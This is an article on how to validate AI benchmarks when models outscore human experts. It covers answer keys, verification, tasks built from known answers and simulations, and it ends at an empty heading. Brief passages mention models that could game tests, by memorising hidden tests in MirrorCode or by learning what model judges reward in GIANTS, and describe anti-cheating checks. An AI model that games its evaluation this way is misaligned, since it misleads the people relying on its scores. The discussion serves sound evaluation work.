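# Validating AI evaluations when models outperform every available human

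## What human experts do for an evaluation, and what goes missing without them

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system an input, such as a question or a piece of work, and applies a rule to the output to decide how well the system did. Developers rely on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, buyers when choosing between models, and governments when writing rules for the technology. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that many models take so that readers can compare their scores. Almost every benchmark has depended on people who knew the subject better than the models did. In a growing number of subjects, testers can no longer find such people and need other grounds for trusting a score.

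*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines common terms for the parts of an evaluation. A task gives the model a fixed input and sets out what counts as success. A trial is one try at a task, and testers run several because a model may respond differently each time. A grader, which may be a computer program, a person or another AI model (a model judge), scores each attempt. Many graders compare the output with an answer key, the recorded answers for the test, and the overall score is then usually the share of tasks passed.

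The answer key can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer or outcome, whether or not anyone knows it. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a fraud detector, which developers test against the recorded judgments of fraud analysts. A computer can grade this test in a second, but the answer key consists entirely of human judgments, so the detector loses marks when it correctly judges a case that the analysts got wrong.

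### The four jobs

People do four jobs in an evaluation: they supply the answers, grade the work, show how hard the tasks are, and provide a score to compare with the model's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, used professionals for all four. Experts with an average of 14 years in their occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Experts also rated the tasks for difficulty and the time they take, which averaged seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the human product with the models' products without knowing which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. The human product served as the standard, and Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat it in 47.6% of comparisons.

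The graders agreed with one another in only 71% of cases, even when the models were still slightly behind the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their measure has no upper limit, because a stronger model's output could later replace the human work as the standard. That would relieve people of only one of the four jobs, and someone would still have to judge which of two documents is better when both are better than the grader could write.

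### One test, four failures

Suppose a good hospital pharmacist writes a test of 100 questions about dangerous drug combinations, but eight answers in the key are wrong. A solver who answered every question correctly would score 92, which is called the score ceiling. A model that also reproduced the pharmacist's mistakes would score 100, and any score above 92 is a sign that the model shares at least some of them. The errors in the key hardly mattered when models were scoring 60.

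Grading fails in a different way, because experts may be unable to judge an answer that goes beyond what they know. Suppose a question requires written advice for a patient on four medicines, and a model's answer includes a warning about an interaction that the pharmacist has never heard of. The pharmacist can mark it wrong, accept it on trust, or spend an afternoon checking the literature. A fluently described but invented interaction would look much the same as a real one. Anthropic describes a mild case from practice, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure.

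Next, the pharmacist adds five questions meant to be harder, and the best model's answers to all five are marked wrong. The questions may be hard, or they may leave out the patient's kidney function, so that two answers are defensible. The pharmacist could normally tell by solving them, but these questions are at the edge of what the pharmacist can solve. In its guide, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first, because when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task. Under the guide's standard for a good task, two experts would independently reach the same verdict and could pass the task themselves. That standard is sensible, but it excludes every task that is beyond the experts.

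Finally, experts provide the scores that models are compared with. Twelve colleagues take the original test and average 71, with a best score of 84. Two models score 88 and 91, above every pharmacist tested, so the human scores don't show whether the second model is better than the first or just luckier. Models have also passed the expert baseline on GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts with doctorates. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. According to its *GPQA Diamond* page, the testing company Vals AI has stopped running new models on that version of the test, where the top three scores as of September 2026 are between 94.7% and 95.45%.

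This last state is saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Saturation is different from models outperforming people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. Its definition of saturation leaves out human scores because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still separate models for some time after all of them have passed the human score.

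### What "superhuman" can mean

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, on the same tasks given to the model. A superhuman score is one above that baseline. Published claims of superhuman performance often leave out who the people were and what conditions they worked under, and these details can completely change what a claim means.

In the weakest sense, a model outperforms humans if it does better than the average person tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median player among those who finished the level, and the organisers did not select participants for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that until the spring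 of 2026 the baseline was higher, set by the second-best player on each level. The choice of baseline matters even more on the previous edition, ARC-AGI-2. Its leaderboard lists a human score of 100%, while a LessWrong forum post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, puts the average tester at about 53%. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, well above the average tester but well below the listed human score.

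A stronger sense is "better than the best individual". IBM's chess and quiz-show machines faced this test when they played Garry Kasparov and Ken Jennings. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) contrast those matches with the human baselines in language benchmarks, which they found careless. In SuperGLUE, the human score was an average of individuals on one task and a majority vote on most others. On one task people had answered only 3% of the questions that the models answered, and on another they were paid $3.60 an hour. Some recent work is much stricter. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 specialists and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading beforehand. They had the same computing budget and time limit as the models. The baseline is the best human attempt on each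 task, which is harder to beat than any one specialist because different people may have the best result on different tasks.

The strongest sense is "better than a team with time and tools". A majority vote barely counts as a team, since the voters never talk, and none of the baselines above measured people who could divide the work and correct one another. Unsolved research problems are a rough substitute for such a baseline. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, most of which had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and four other models settled none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five, including a question that Erdős first posed in 1931. Mathematicians had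 failed to answer that question, but nobody measured how many hours they had spent on it, and Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solvable by a small adjustment to known methods that everyone had missed.

### When ordinary benchmarking stops working

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, published in February 2026, name the point at which the human jobs can no longer be done the "post-comprehension regime". They define it by four conditions, any one of which is enough:

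- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard for the best models.
- Ground truth is unavailable: even when a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot verify it.
- People cannot judge whole solutions.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

They base the first condition on what a useful question needs: models must fail it, it must have a definite answer, and a person must be able to write it with reasonable effort. Few people can still write such questions, and making a problem longer or more complicated tends to add ambiguity faster than difficulty. The last condition follows from the same shortage of people, because working out why a question looks hard takes nearly as much expertise as solving it. A question can look hard because it needs a new idea, omits something, assumes knowledge the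 reader lacks, or has no solution.

Their own experiment, in which models wrote questions for each other, suggests what happens to an examiner weaker than the candidates. GPT-3.5, the weakest of eight models, wrote a valid question and answered it correctly in only 8 of 44 fields of mathematics, with up to five tries in each. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44. An old model is an imperfect stand-in for a human expert, but the result supports the view that the abilities to write good questions and to solve them decline together.

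These conditions need not arise together. Mathematicians still have hard questions, such as the 63 Erdős conjectures that remain unsolved after every attempt, but they have no answer key for them and can only guess how difficult each one is. Bloom, who chose the problems, calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and acknowledges that some may have surprisingly simple solutions.

### Checking can be easier than solving

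Testers can do without an answer key when people or programs can recognise a right answer that they could not have found. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses sudoku as a simple example, since solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while checking a filled grid takes a moment. Testers can partly create this gap themselves. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written thorough test cases, a computer can check any number of submissions.

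Some problems in research mathematics have answers that a program can check, such as a formula or a construction. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 of these problems, most of them unsolved. Proof-checking software such as Lean goes further by verifying every step of a formally written proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept solutions only in this form. Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof solves the problem, because people would have to trust the model again if it wrote a proof too long for them to read. This seems wrong, since the software checks every step however long the proof is, and people need to trust only that software. Two of their other objections are stronger: much important work is hard to state formally, and the formal statement may not match the question people meant to ask.

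Some tasks are at least as hard to check as to solve. In another of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but confirming that it works would take years of study. Other tasks have checks that can confirm a correct answer but cannot show that none exists. A program can verify that a proposed object has the required properties, but if no such object exists, the task is impossible and a model's failure is uninformative. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the makers of one such benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, expect 10–40% of its problems to be unsolvable in this sense. Most open problems in mathematics do not fit this format because they ask for a general proof.

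Wei predicts that models will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, because easy checks also make good training signals. If so, an evaluator who uses only such tasks will tend to see models at their best.

When nobody can check a whole answer, people may still be able to check a claimed error in it. Marro and colleagues use the term "witness" for a specific error that a reader can confirm without going through the whole answer, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof or a failing test case. An answer may still be wrong even if nobody finds a witness, and Marro and colleagues accept that subjective questions mostly do not allow this kind of check.

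Evaluations of professional judgment rely on panels of experts. *EuroExec* (2026) used more than 4,000 expert hours to grade models on 413 questions about executive decisions, and its separate grading methods ranked the models almost identically. Agreement is harder to get in medicine, where *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that changing evidence and a lack of clinical consensus make expert ratings inconsistent. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page or product to different users and measures which does better. Individually they did no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. A model could therefore beat this panel, and have a superhuman score, while doing no better than chance.

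Where the task allows it, an evaluator should look for a known answer, a simulation, a proof or a measured outcome before convening a panel of experts. An evaluator may need several of these to check the different parts of a long piece of work.

| Kind of task | Source of truth | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone already has the answer and the model has not seen it | Known answer | A measurement held back from publication | The record may be wrong, or may have reached the model in training |
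| The task plays out under rules that a computer can run | Simulation | Actions needed to finish a level of a game | The simulated world may differ from the real one |
| The answer is a formal proof or working code, or it predicts an event | Proof or measured outcome | An Erdős conjecture stated in Lean; the result of an A/B test | The formal statement or the tests may miss the point; outcomes can take years |
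| Professionals have standards but no single right answer | Expert panel | Advice on an executive decision | Experts disagree, or share the same error |
| The answer is too long or too hard to judge whole, but single errors are visible | Partial check | A long proof in ordinary language | Surviving the check does not make the answer correct |

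## Building tasks from answers already known

An examiner who starts from the answer can set a problem they couldn't solve themselves. One way is to carry out an operation that is easy to do but hard to undo, give the model the result, and keep the starting point as the answer key. Another is to take difficult work that somebody else has already done, such as a program or a proof, and hide it from the model. Neither method requires an expert who is better than the model, but the examiner does need to know how the construction can go wrong, because a task built backwards may be much easier than it looks.

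### Running an easy step forwards

Most people can multiply 83 by 97 on paper in a minute and get 8,051. Finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes longer, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time, and much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty. An examiner who picks two such primes at random therefore knows the answer to a problem that the examiner could not realistically solve. To grade a response, a computer only has to multiply the submitted factors and compare the result with the original product.

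Calculus has a similar pair of operations. Differentiation finds the rate at which a function changes, and a first-year student can apply its rules to almost any formula. Integration undoes differentiation, and no equally simple set of rules exists for it. Suppose an examiner writes down the function x²·e^(sin x). Differentiating it gives

x·e^(sin x)·(2 + x·cos x),

and the question for the model is to find a function with this derivative. Writing the question took one line of work. Before using it, the examiner should check whether the answer is unique, whether a solver could guess it, whether it has leaked, whether there is a shortcut, and whether questions made this way resemble those that people meet in practice.

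The question has more than one correct answer, because adding 7 to the function leaves its derivative unchanged. A solver may also write the same function in a form that looks different. A grader that compared submissions with the answer key would therefore fail some correct solvers. It should instead differentiate each submission and compare the result with the function in the question at, say, twenty random values of x. Alternatively, the examiner could ask for the area under the curve between 0 and π, which is the single number π².

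The answer to the second version is easy to guess. A solver can compute the area under the curve numerically, get 9.8696, and recognise π² without solving the integral analytically. The version that asks for a function is safer because a random formula has almost no chance of passing at twenty points.

Leaks are unlikely if a program generates the function on the day of the test, because the exact question has probably never existed before. A function from a textbook exercise is riskier, and any question the examiner reuses needs the same leak tests as any benchmark.

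The shortcut is the serious problem. Both terms of the derivative still contain the factor e^(sin x), so a solver who suspects how the examiner made the question can assume that the answer is an unknown function g times e^(sin x). The derivative of that product is e^(sin x)·(g′ + g·cos x), where g′ is the derivative of g. In the question, cos x is multiplied by x², so the solver can guess that g is x², and its derivative, 2x, accounts for the rest. Matching two terms this way shows little wider skill at integration. The prime numbers above have a comparable flaw. Because 83 and 97 are close together, 8,051 is only slightly less than a square. It equals 90² − 7², which factors immediately into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). To look for such flaws, a test builder can write the simplest program that exploits a suspected shortcut and run it on the whole test. If that program scores 80%, the test mostly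 measures whether a solver has noticed the shortcut.

Resemblance to real problems is probably the hardest check to pass. If the examiner changes the 2 in the question to a 3, the integral no longer has a formula made from the standard functions. Integrals that engineers meet at work often have no such formula, and the engineer does not know in advance which ones do. Every question made by differentiation has one, so a model that always expects a neat answer is never marked down for it. This bias arises because the builder starts from answers that are easy to write down, and practical problems do not arise that way. A builder can reduce the bias by adding integrals from engineering and physics, including some known to have no formula, and reporting scores for the two groups separately. If a model does much better on the constructed questions, its score on them is a poor guide to how it will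 do on practical work.

### Hiding a finished program

MirrorCode applies the same idea to software. It comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks. A model has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, without seeing the original's code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and cryptographic software. The model can run the original on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some sample tests, but has no internet access.

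Epoch AI takes its tests from the original program's own test suite, from real-world data, and from inputs written with the help of a language model. The original program supplies the correct output for each test, so nobody on the team needs to know how to write the program or what it should output. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and a solution passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test. Grading the output also means that a task doesn't need a single correct program, since many different programs can behave identically.

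Much of the design is meant to block shortcuts. A model could store the sample answers in a table instead of writing a working program, so Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. A model could also call the original program from inside its own, so Epoch AI grades the model's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. To test these safeguards, Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded under the current setup.

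Leaks are harder to exclude because the targets are open-source programs, and models have probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed signs of memorisation. This suggests that memory was not the main reason for success, although Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped. A builder with enough money could commission new programs, since a program defines its own correct output even if nobody has used it.

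In April 2026, Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) presented preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. When the full benchmark came out in June, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The clearest success was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. This wide range is Epoch AI's judgment, not a measured human baseline. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only a rare case involving dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so the task remains unsolved. That rule seems harsh here, but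 a looser one would require somebody to decide which errors matter.

A member of METR's staff has said that MirrorCode was less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite than hoped, and that it seemed partly saturated while still in development. Some difference is to be expected when tasks are built backwards from a finished program, because that program settles every question about what the new one should do, and the model can consult it as often as it likes. Programmers more often start from a vague request and spend much of their time finding out what the customer wants. A high score on MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that a model can build large software to an exact specification, but much weaker evidence that it can do work for which nobody has written one.

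To avoid saturation, a builder has to choose objects that will still be hard to reconstruct when the test is published, but models may improve faster than the builder can work. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the 15 larger programs and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for each attempt. Its scores are not directly comparable with those in Epoch AI's paper, which covered all 25 programs under different limits.

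### Asking for proofs that nobody has published

Researchers often solve problems before they publish the solutions, and *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to test models on research mathematics. In February 2026, the organisers posted ten questions that had come up in their own work and that they had already solved, with proofs of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. The organisers posted the answers online in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

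The first batch was an open experiment without official grades, and the organisers did not control how participants used their models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, for which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help.

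They also took more care in choosing the problems. Contributors had to keep their problems away from AI systems unless the provider had agreed to store nothing. They wrote a full proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked, and described its strategy and difficulty in advance. They then tried the candidate problems on several leading models, and the organisers dropped two. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search had found a reference that led quickly to the answer to the other. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. This screening is sensible, but it may tilt the test towards problems that the models of the day found hard.

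Grading was not easy, even with the authors' proofs. Four of the ten problems had yes-or-no answers, so a guess would have had an even chance of being right if no proof had been required. A correct proof can also differ greatly from the authors' proof. One problem asked for which values of a probability p a certain inequality holds. Its authors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. The solution from ProofCouncil, a system built mainly by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, did not make that connection, but it passed because it proved the inequality for a different set of values, some of which appeared to be new. A program that compared this solution with the authors' result would probably have marked it wrong.

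The organisers therefore brought in thirty mathematicians, who graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. At least two of them read each solution. They used four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and solutions in the top two passed. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers told the referees to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. The referees found that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Proof-checking software could do some of this reading, but somebody would first have to state each problem formally.

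Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven basically right. The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem that had taken its authors four to five weeks, using a different approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on another problem that had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work.

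A problem whose answer is unpublished can still be solvable by adapting a published proof. The mathematician Richard Schwartz based one problem on his own proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had stood open for almost 50 years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and some even reused its labels without citing it. The solutions were valid, and adapting a proof to a new setting takes skill, but they are better evidence of that skill than of the ability to find a new idea.

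In the third batch, in October 2026, the maximum length of the authors' proofs rose to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a wrong proof. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a solution. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models inside ProofCouncil, solved seven on its own for $36. MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists as running on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none and cost about $2,000.

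First Proof presents the two leading results as each improving on the previous batch by two problems. A survey of AI in formal mathematics, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring rules had changed. The improvement calls for the same caution, since with only ten problems in each batch, a slightly easier selection could explain a gain of two.

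Each batch also allows only one clean test. After the October solutions came out, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported a test of another system on the same problems. The system worked offline, without the authors' descriptions of their proofs, and a second model compared its results with the published answers. The paper states that this comparison was not a review of the proofs, so its scores do not mean the same thing as the referees' scores.

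### Anticipating a later paper

Task builders can also get answers from old research by treating a published paper as the outcome to predict. In *GIANTS* (April 2026), He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues gave models summaries of two earlier papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. In their example, one earlier paper shows that neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself. The later paper is AlphaGo, which combined both ideas to play Go.

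Language models did nearly all the construction. For each of about 17,800 papers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked two cited papers whose ideas the paper combined, summarised them, and explained how the ideas fitted together. The larger Gemini 3 Pro rewrote that explanation as a standalone statement, which became the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the key. On a sample of 60 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the average ratings of two doctoral students, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. That is reasonable support for the judge, but the students used the same key, so their ratings are no evidence that the key describes the papers correctly. Both students were also in computer science, while the benchmark covers eight fields, including economics and biology.

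Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. A score at that level means the answer is on the right topic but misses the core contribution. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to raise its similarity scores, and the resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gain could come from learning what model judges score highly. But at least part of it seems real, because training and testing used different judges, and human raters found GIANTS-4B's answers closer to the key than Qwen3-4B's in about 90% of comparisons.

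The test does poorly on uniqueness. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that two papers can lead to many good ideas, but the answer key contains only one published idea. A model that proposed a better idea would get a low score. The score measures how close the model comes to what human researchers did, so the method is unsuitable for showing that a model is better than they are.

Some test papers may also have leaked into the models' training data. The papers date from after 1 July 2023, which kept them out of the extra training for GIANTS-4B. But the Qwen and Gemini models came out in 2025, and their original training may have included many of the papers. A safer version would use only papers that appeared after every model in the comparison was trained.

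Hindsight also makes the task easier than real research. He-Yueya and colleagues kept only papers with at least two citations, and where several papers came from the same pair, they kept the most cited one. The model therefore always receives two papers that somebody combined with some success, while a researcher has to choose from thousands. He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately left out this choice to study the combining of ideas separately. Testing the choice would require pairs of papers that led nowhere, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts to combine ideas.

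### Problems without an answer to start from

Backwards construction works only for problems whose answers someone can make or obtain first. Builders can generate endless factoring and integration problems at any level of difficulty, but few kinds of work have such an easy forward step. For example, nobody can write down an effective treatment and work backwards to the disease. Answers taken from people's work cover a wider range of subjects but are much scarcer. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year. In the eight months between the first and third batches, the permitted length of a proof rose from about five pages to 12, and the best system still solved nine of the ten problems. Longer proofs would make harder tests but take mathematicians longer to write and referee.

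Answers that come from people also limit what a high score can show. A system that solved all ten First Proof problems would have worked across more fields in a day than any one mathematician could, but specialists would already have reached every result. The same model can do far worse on unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, but a pre-release version settled only two of the 68 Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom set it. The comparison is rough, since the model also had to write those proofs in Lean, but it is still a reason not to assume that success on solved problems carries over to open ones.

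Many practical questions have neither an easy forward step nor a finished answer to hide. For some of these, the builder can still set the correct answer in advance, for example by planting a known effect in a simulated population of patients.

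## Scoring in a simulation

A simulation is a program that imitates part of the world by calculating what would happen after each action. It lets a tester grade decisions that no expert could judge in advance. For example, if the program can calculate how many cans of cola customers would buy at each price on a given day, the tester can grade a model's choice of price without knowing the best one. The designers have to know how the world responds to an action, which is often easier to find out than which action is best.

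Testers use simulations either to score the outcome of a model's decisions or to generate artificial data from a hidden rule and check whether the model recovers the rule.

### Playing out a model's decisions

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, looks for suppliers online, orders stock by email and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

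A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppose one message offers to buy 300 cans from a new wholesaler. Even an experienced shopkeeper could hardly grade that message by itself, because its value depends on the following months. The simulation plays out those months, so the final balance includes the offer's effect, but it doesn't show which decisions were good. To test the offer, a tester could return to a saved copy of that day, change only that decision and run the rest of the year many times.

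Andon Labs reports the average balance over several runs. Its leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, a range that includes the scores of the next two models.

### Planting an answer in artificial data

Suppose a statistician writes a program that generates fictional records for 10,000 patients, in which a drug helps only those with kidney disease. The statistician gives the records to a model and asks which patients the drug helps. The statistician knows the correct answer, even if no human analyst could have found the pattern in the data.

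In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) applied this method to a question that has no answer key, which is how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared out. AllotNet is a small statistical model meant to learn people's priorities from their choices in an online survey. If it learned from real responses and ranked one criterion above another, nobody could check the result. Nowak therefore simulated a population and set its priorities in advance. The population has eight moral types, which weight seven criteria differently, and the mix of types varies between five regions. Nowak also built in biases, including a tendency to favour one's own group that is weak overall but concentrated in a minority.

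A generator ran these artificial people through the survey's own software, producing 104 million responses. The training program never read the planted values. Nowak set sixteen checks before training began, and AllotNet passed them all. It ranked the seven criteria in the planted order and traced the in-group bias to one of its eight components. Nowak points out that two of the checks were weaker than their titles. One title implied that one group of survey sessions gave better estimates than another, but AllotNet could pass even if the first group's estimates were slightly worse.

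With planted data, evaluators can also work out the highest achievable score, which is usually unknown for real data. A second part of AllotNet predicts how aid changes a household's circumstances, and the simulation deliberately adds measurement error to the outcomes. Because of that error, even a perfect predictor could explain only 62.3% of the variation in recorded changes to household assets. AllotNet explained 61.7%. An earlier draft of the paper called this result moderate because 38% of the variation was unexplained.

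A high score can also mean that the task was easy. AllotNet includes a planner that divides a budget among households, and its plan achieved 99.4% of the benefit of a reference plan based on the true simulated outcomes. That would mean little if splitting the budget equally worked nearly as well, but Nowak had checked before training that a reference plan beat an equal split by 39%.

The definition of benefit counts households and ignores how many people live in them, a problem the planner's score could not reveal. Meeting the same share of a family's needs earns the same credit whether the family has two people or eight, but costs far more for the larger family. Of the 1,000 households that AllotNet ranked highest for need, 616 received nothing, and their median living costs were 55% higher than those of the households it served. A planner with a perfect score would have the same bias. Nowak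 found the problem by looking at which households the plan left out.

The test was also much easier than the real study will be. AllotNet had about 98 million usable choices to learn from, while Nowak expects the survey to yield several thousand comparisons per subgroup. A better test would build the same patterns into a sample of that size. Even then, as Nowak acknowledges, success would provide no evidence about what real people value or how aid affects them.

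### Checking the simulation before the model

The first step is to check that the code does what its designers intended. Some cases have obvious answers. An empty vending machine should sell nothing, and money should never appear from nowhere. AllotNet's artificial survey shows why this matters. A database kept failing when it ran out of memory, and 260,712 of 766,000 attempted sessions in one phase produced errors. The progress counter counted attempts, so it didn't show the loss. Sessions cut short by the failures then pushed the survey's completion rate outside its intended range, but the check on that rate passed because its limits were too loose.

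The second step is to compare the simulation with real measurements, because correct code can still contain a wrong assumption about the world. Robotics offers some of the clearest evidence, since researchers can test a policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on the same task in simulation and on hardware. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for four policies on three tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the pairs of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. The result is encouraging, but four policies are a small sample, and testing each of them under several conditions adds little evidence about how well the simulation would predict the real performance of a fifth policy.

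Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked their simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The simulator is a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, and people watch the video to judge whether the robot succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. For the best policy, the researchers also changed the background and added unfamiliar objects, and found a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real success across these conditions.

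*RoboWorld* (2026) also compared eight policies and found that agreement with a real-world leaderboard improved as the number of simulated trials grew. In a much smaller check, *RobotArena ∞* (2025) recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, for three policies. Two succeeded and one failed, both in the simulation and in reality. Tossing a coin for each policy would match all three results one time in eight.

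The third step is to test new models only in the range where the comparison held. For the video simulator, that means short tasks at a table, because each episode lasted eight seconds. Choromanski and colleagues report that the simulator renders contact between small objects badly, and that an object sometimes appears from nowhere while the robot is handling another. Its scores are therefore poor evidence of whether a robot can thread a needle or cook a meal. A tester should write down the permitted tasks, durations and conditions before seeing how a new model performs.

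A simulation can still be useful outside that range for finding possible failures, which can then be checked in reality. In one simulated scene, a robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated the scene with props, and the real robot did the same.

### The right ranking with the wrong success rates

Suppose a warehouse tests four robots on real shelves and then in a simulation:

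| Robot | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% |
| D | 45% | 30% |

The simulation ranks the robots correctly, and the Pearson correlation is exactly 1 because every simulated rate is two-thirds of the real one. But the simulated rates are too low by an average of 22.5 percentage points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, reports this kind of average difference separately, as the mean bias error. If the warehouse requires a success rate of 70%, the simulation would lead it to reject all four robots, although A and B are good enough. A simulation whose rates were too high could lead it to buy robots that don't meet the requirement.

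The warehouse can correct the simulated rates by multiplying them by 1.5. A new robot that scores 45% in the simulation should succeed about 67.5% of the time in reality. But if a much better robot scores 80%, the same correction gives an impossible 120%. The relationship must change somewhere above robot A's score, and the four measurements don't show where. The same problem arises with any model stronger than the ones used to check the simulation.

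The Spearman correlation compares only the real and simulated rankings, so it does not reflect how much two misranked robots differ in reality. Suppose the simulation had given robot C 52%, just above robot B. The correlation would fall from 1 to 0.8, and it would fall by the same amount if B and C really differed by only one point, when the mistake would hardly matter. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. For each robot, the tester finds the largest real difference between it and any robot that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across all the robots. The largest difference is 15 points for B and for C, and zero for A and for D, so the average is 7.5. If B and C really differed by one point, the average would be 0.5.

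*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation and the rank violation. The robots in the table would get perfect scores on all three, so a tester who cares about actual success rates should also report the mean bias error.

### A simulated business and real ones

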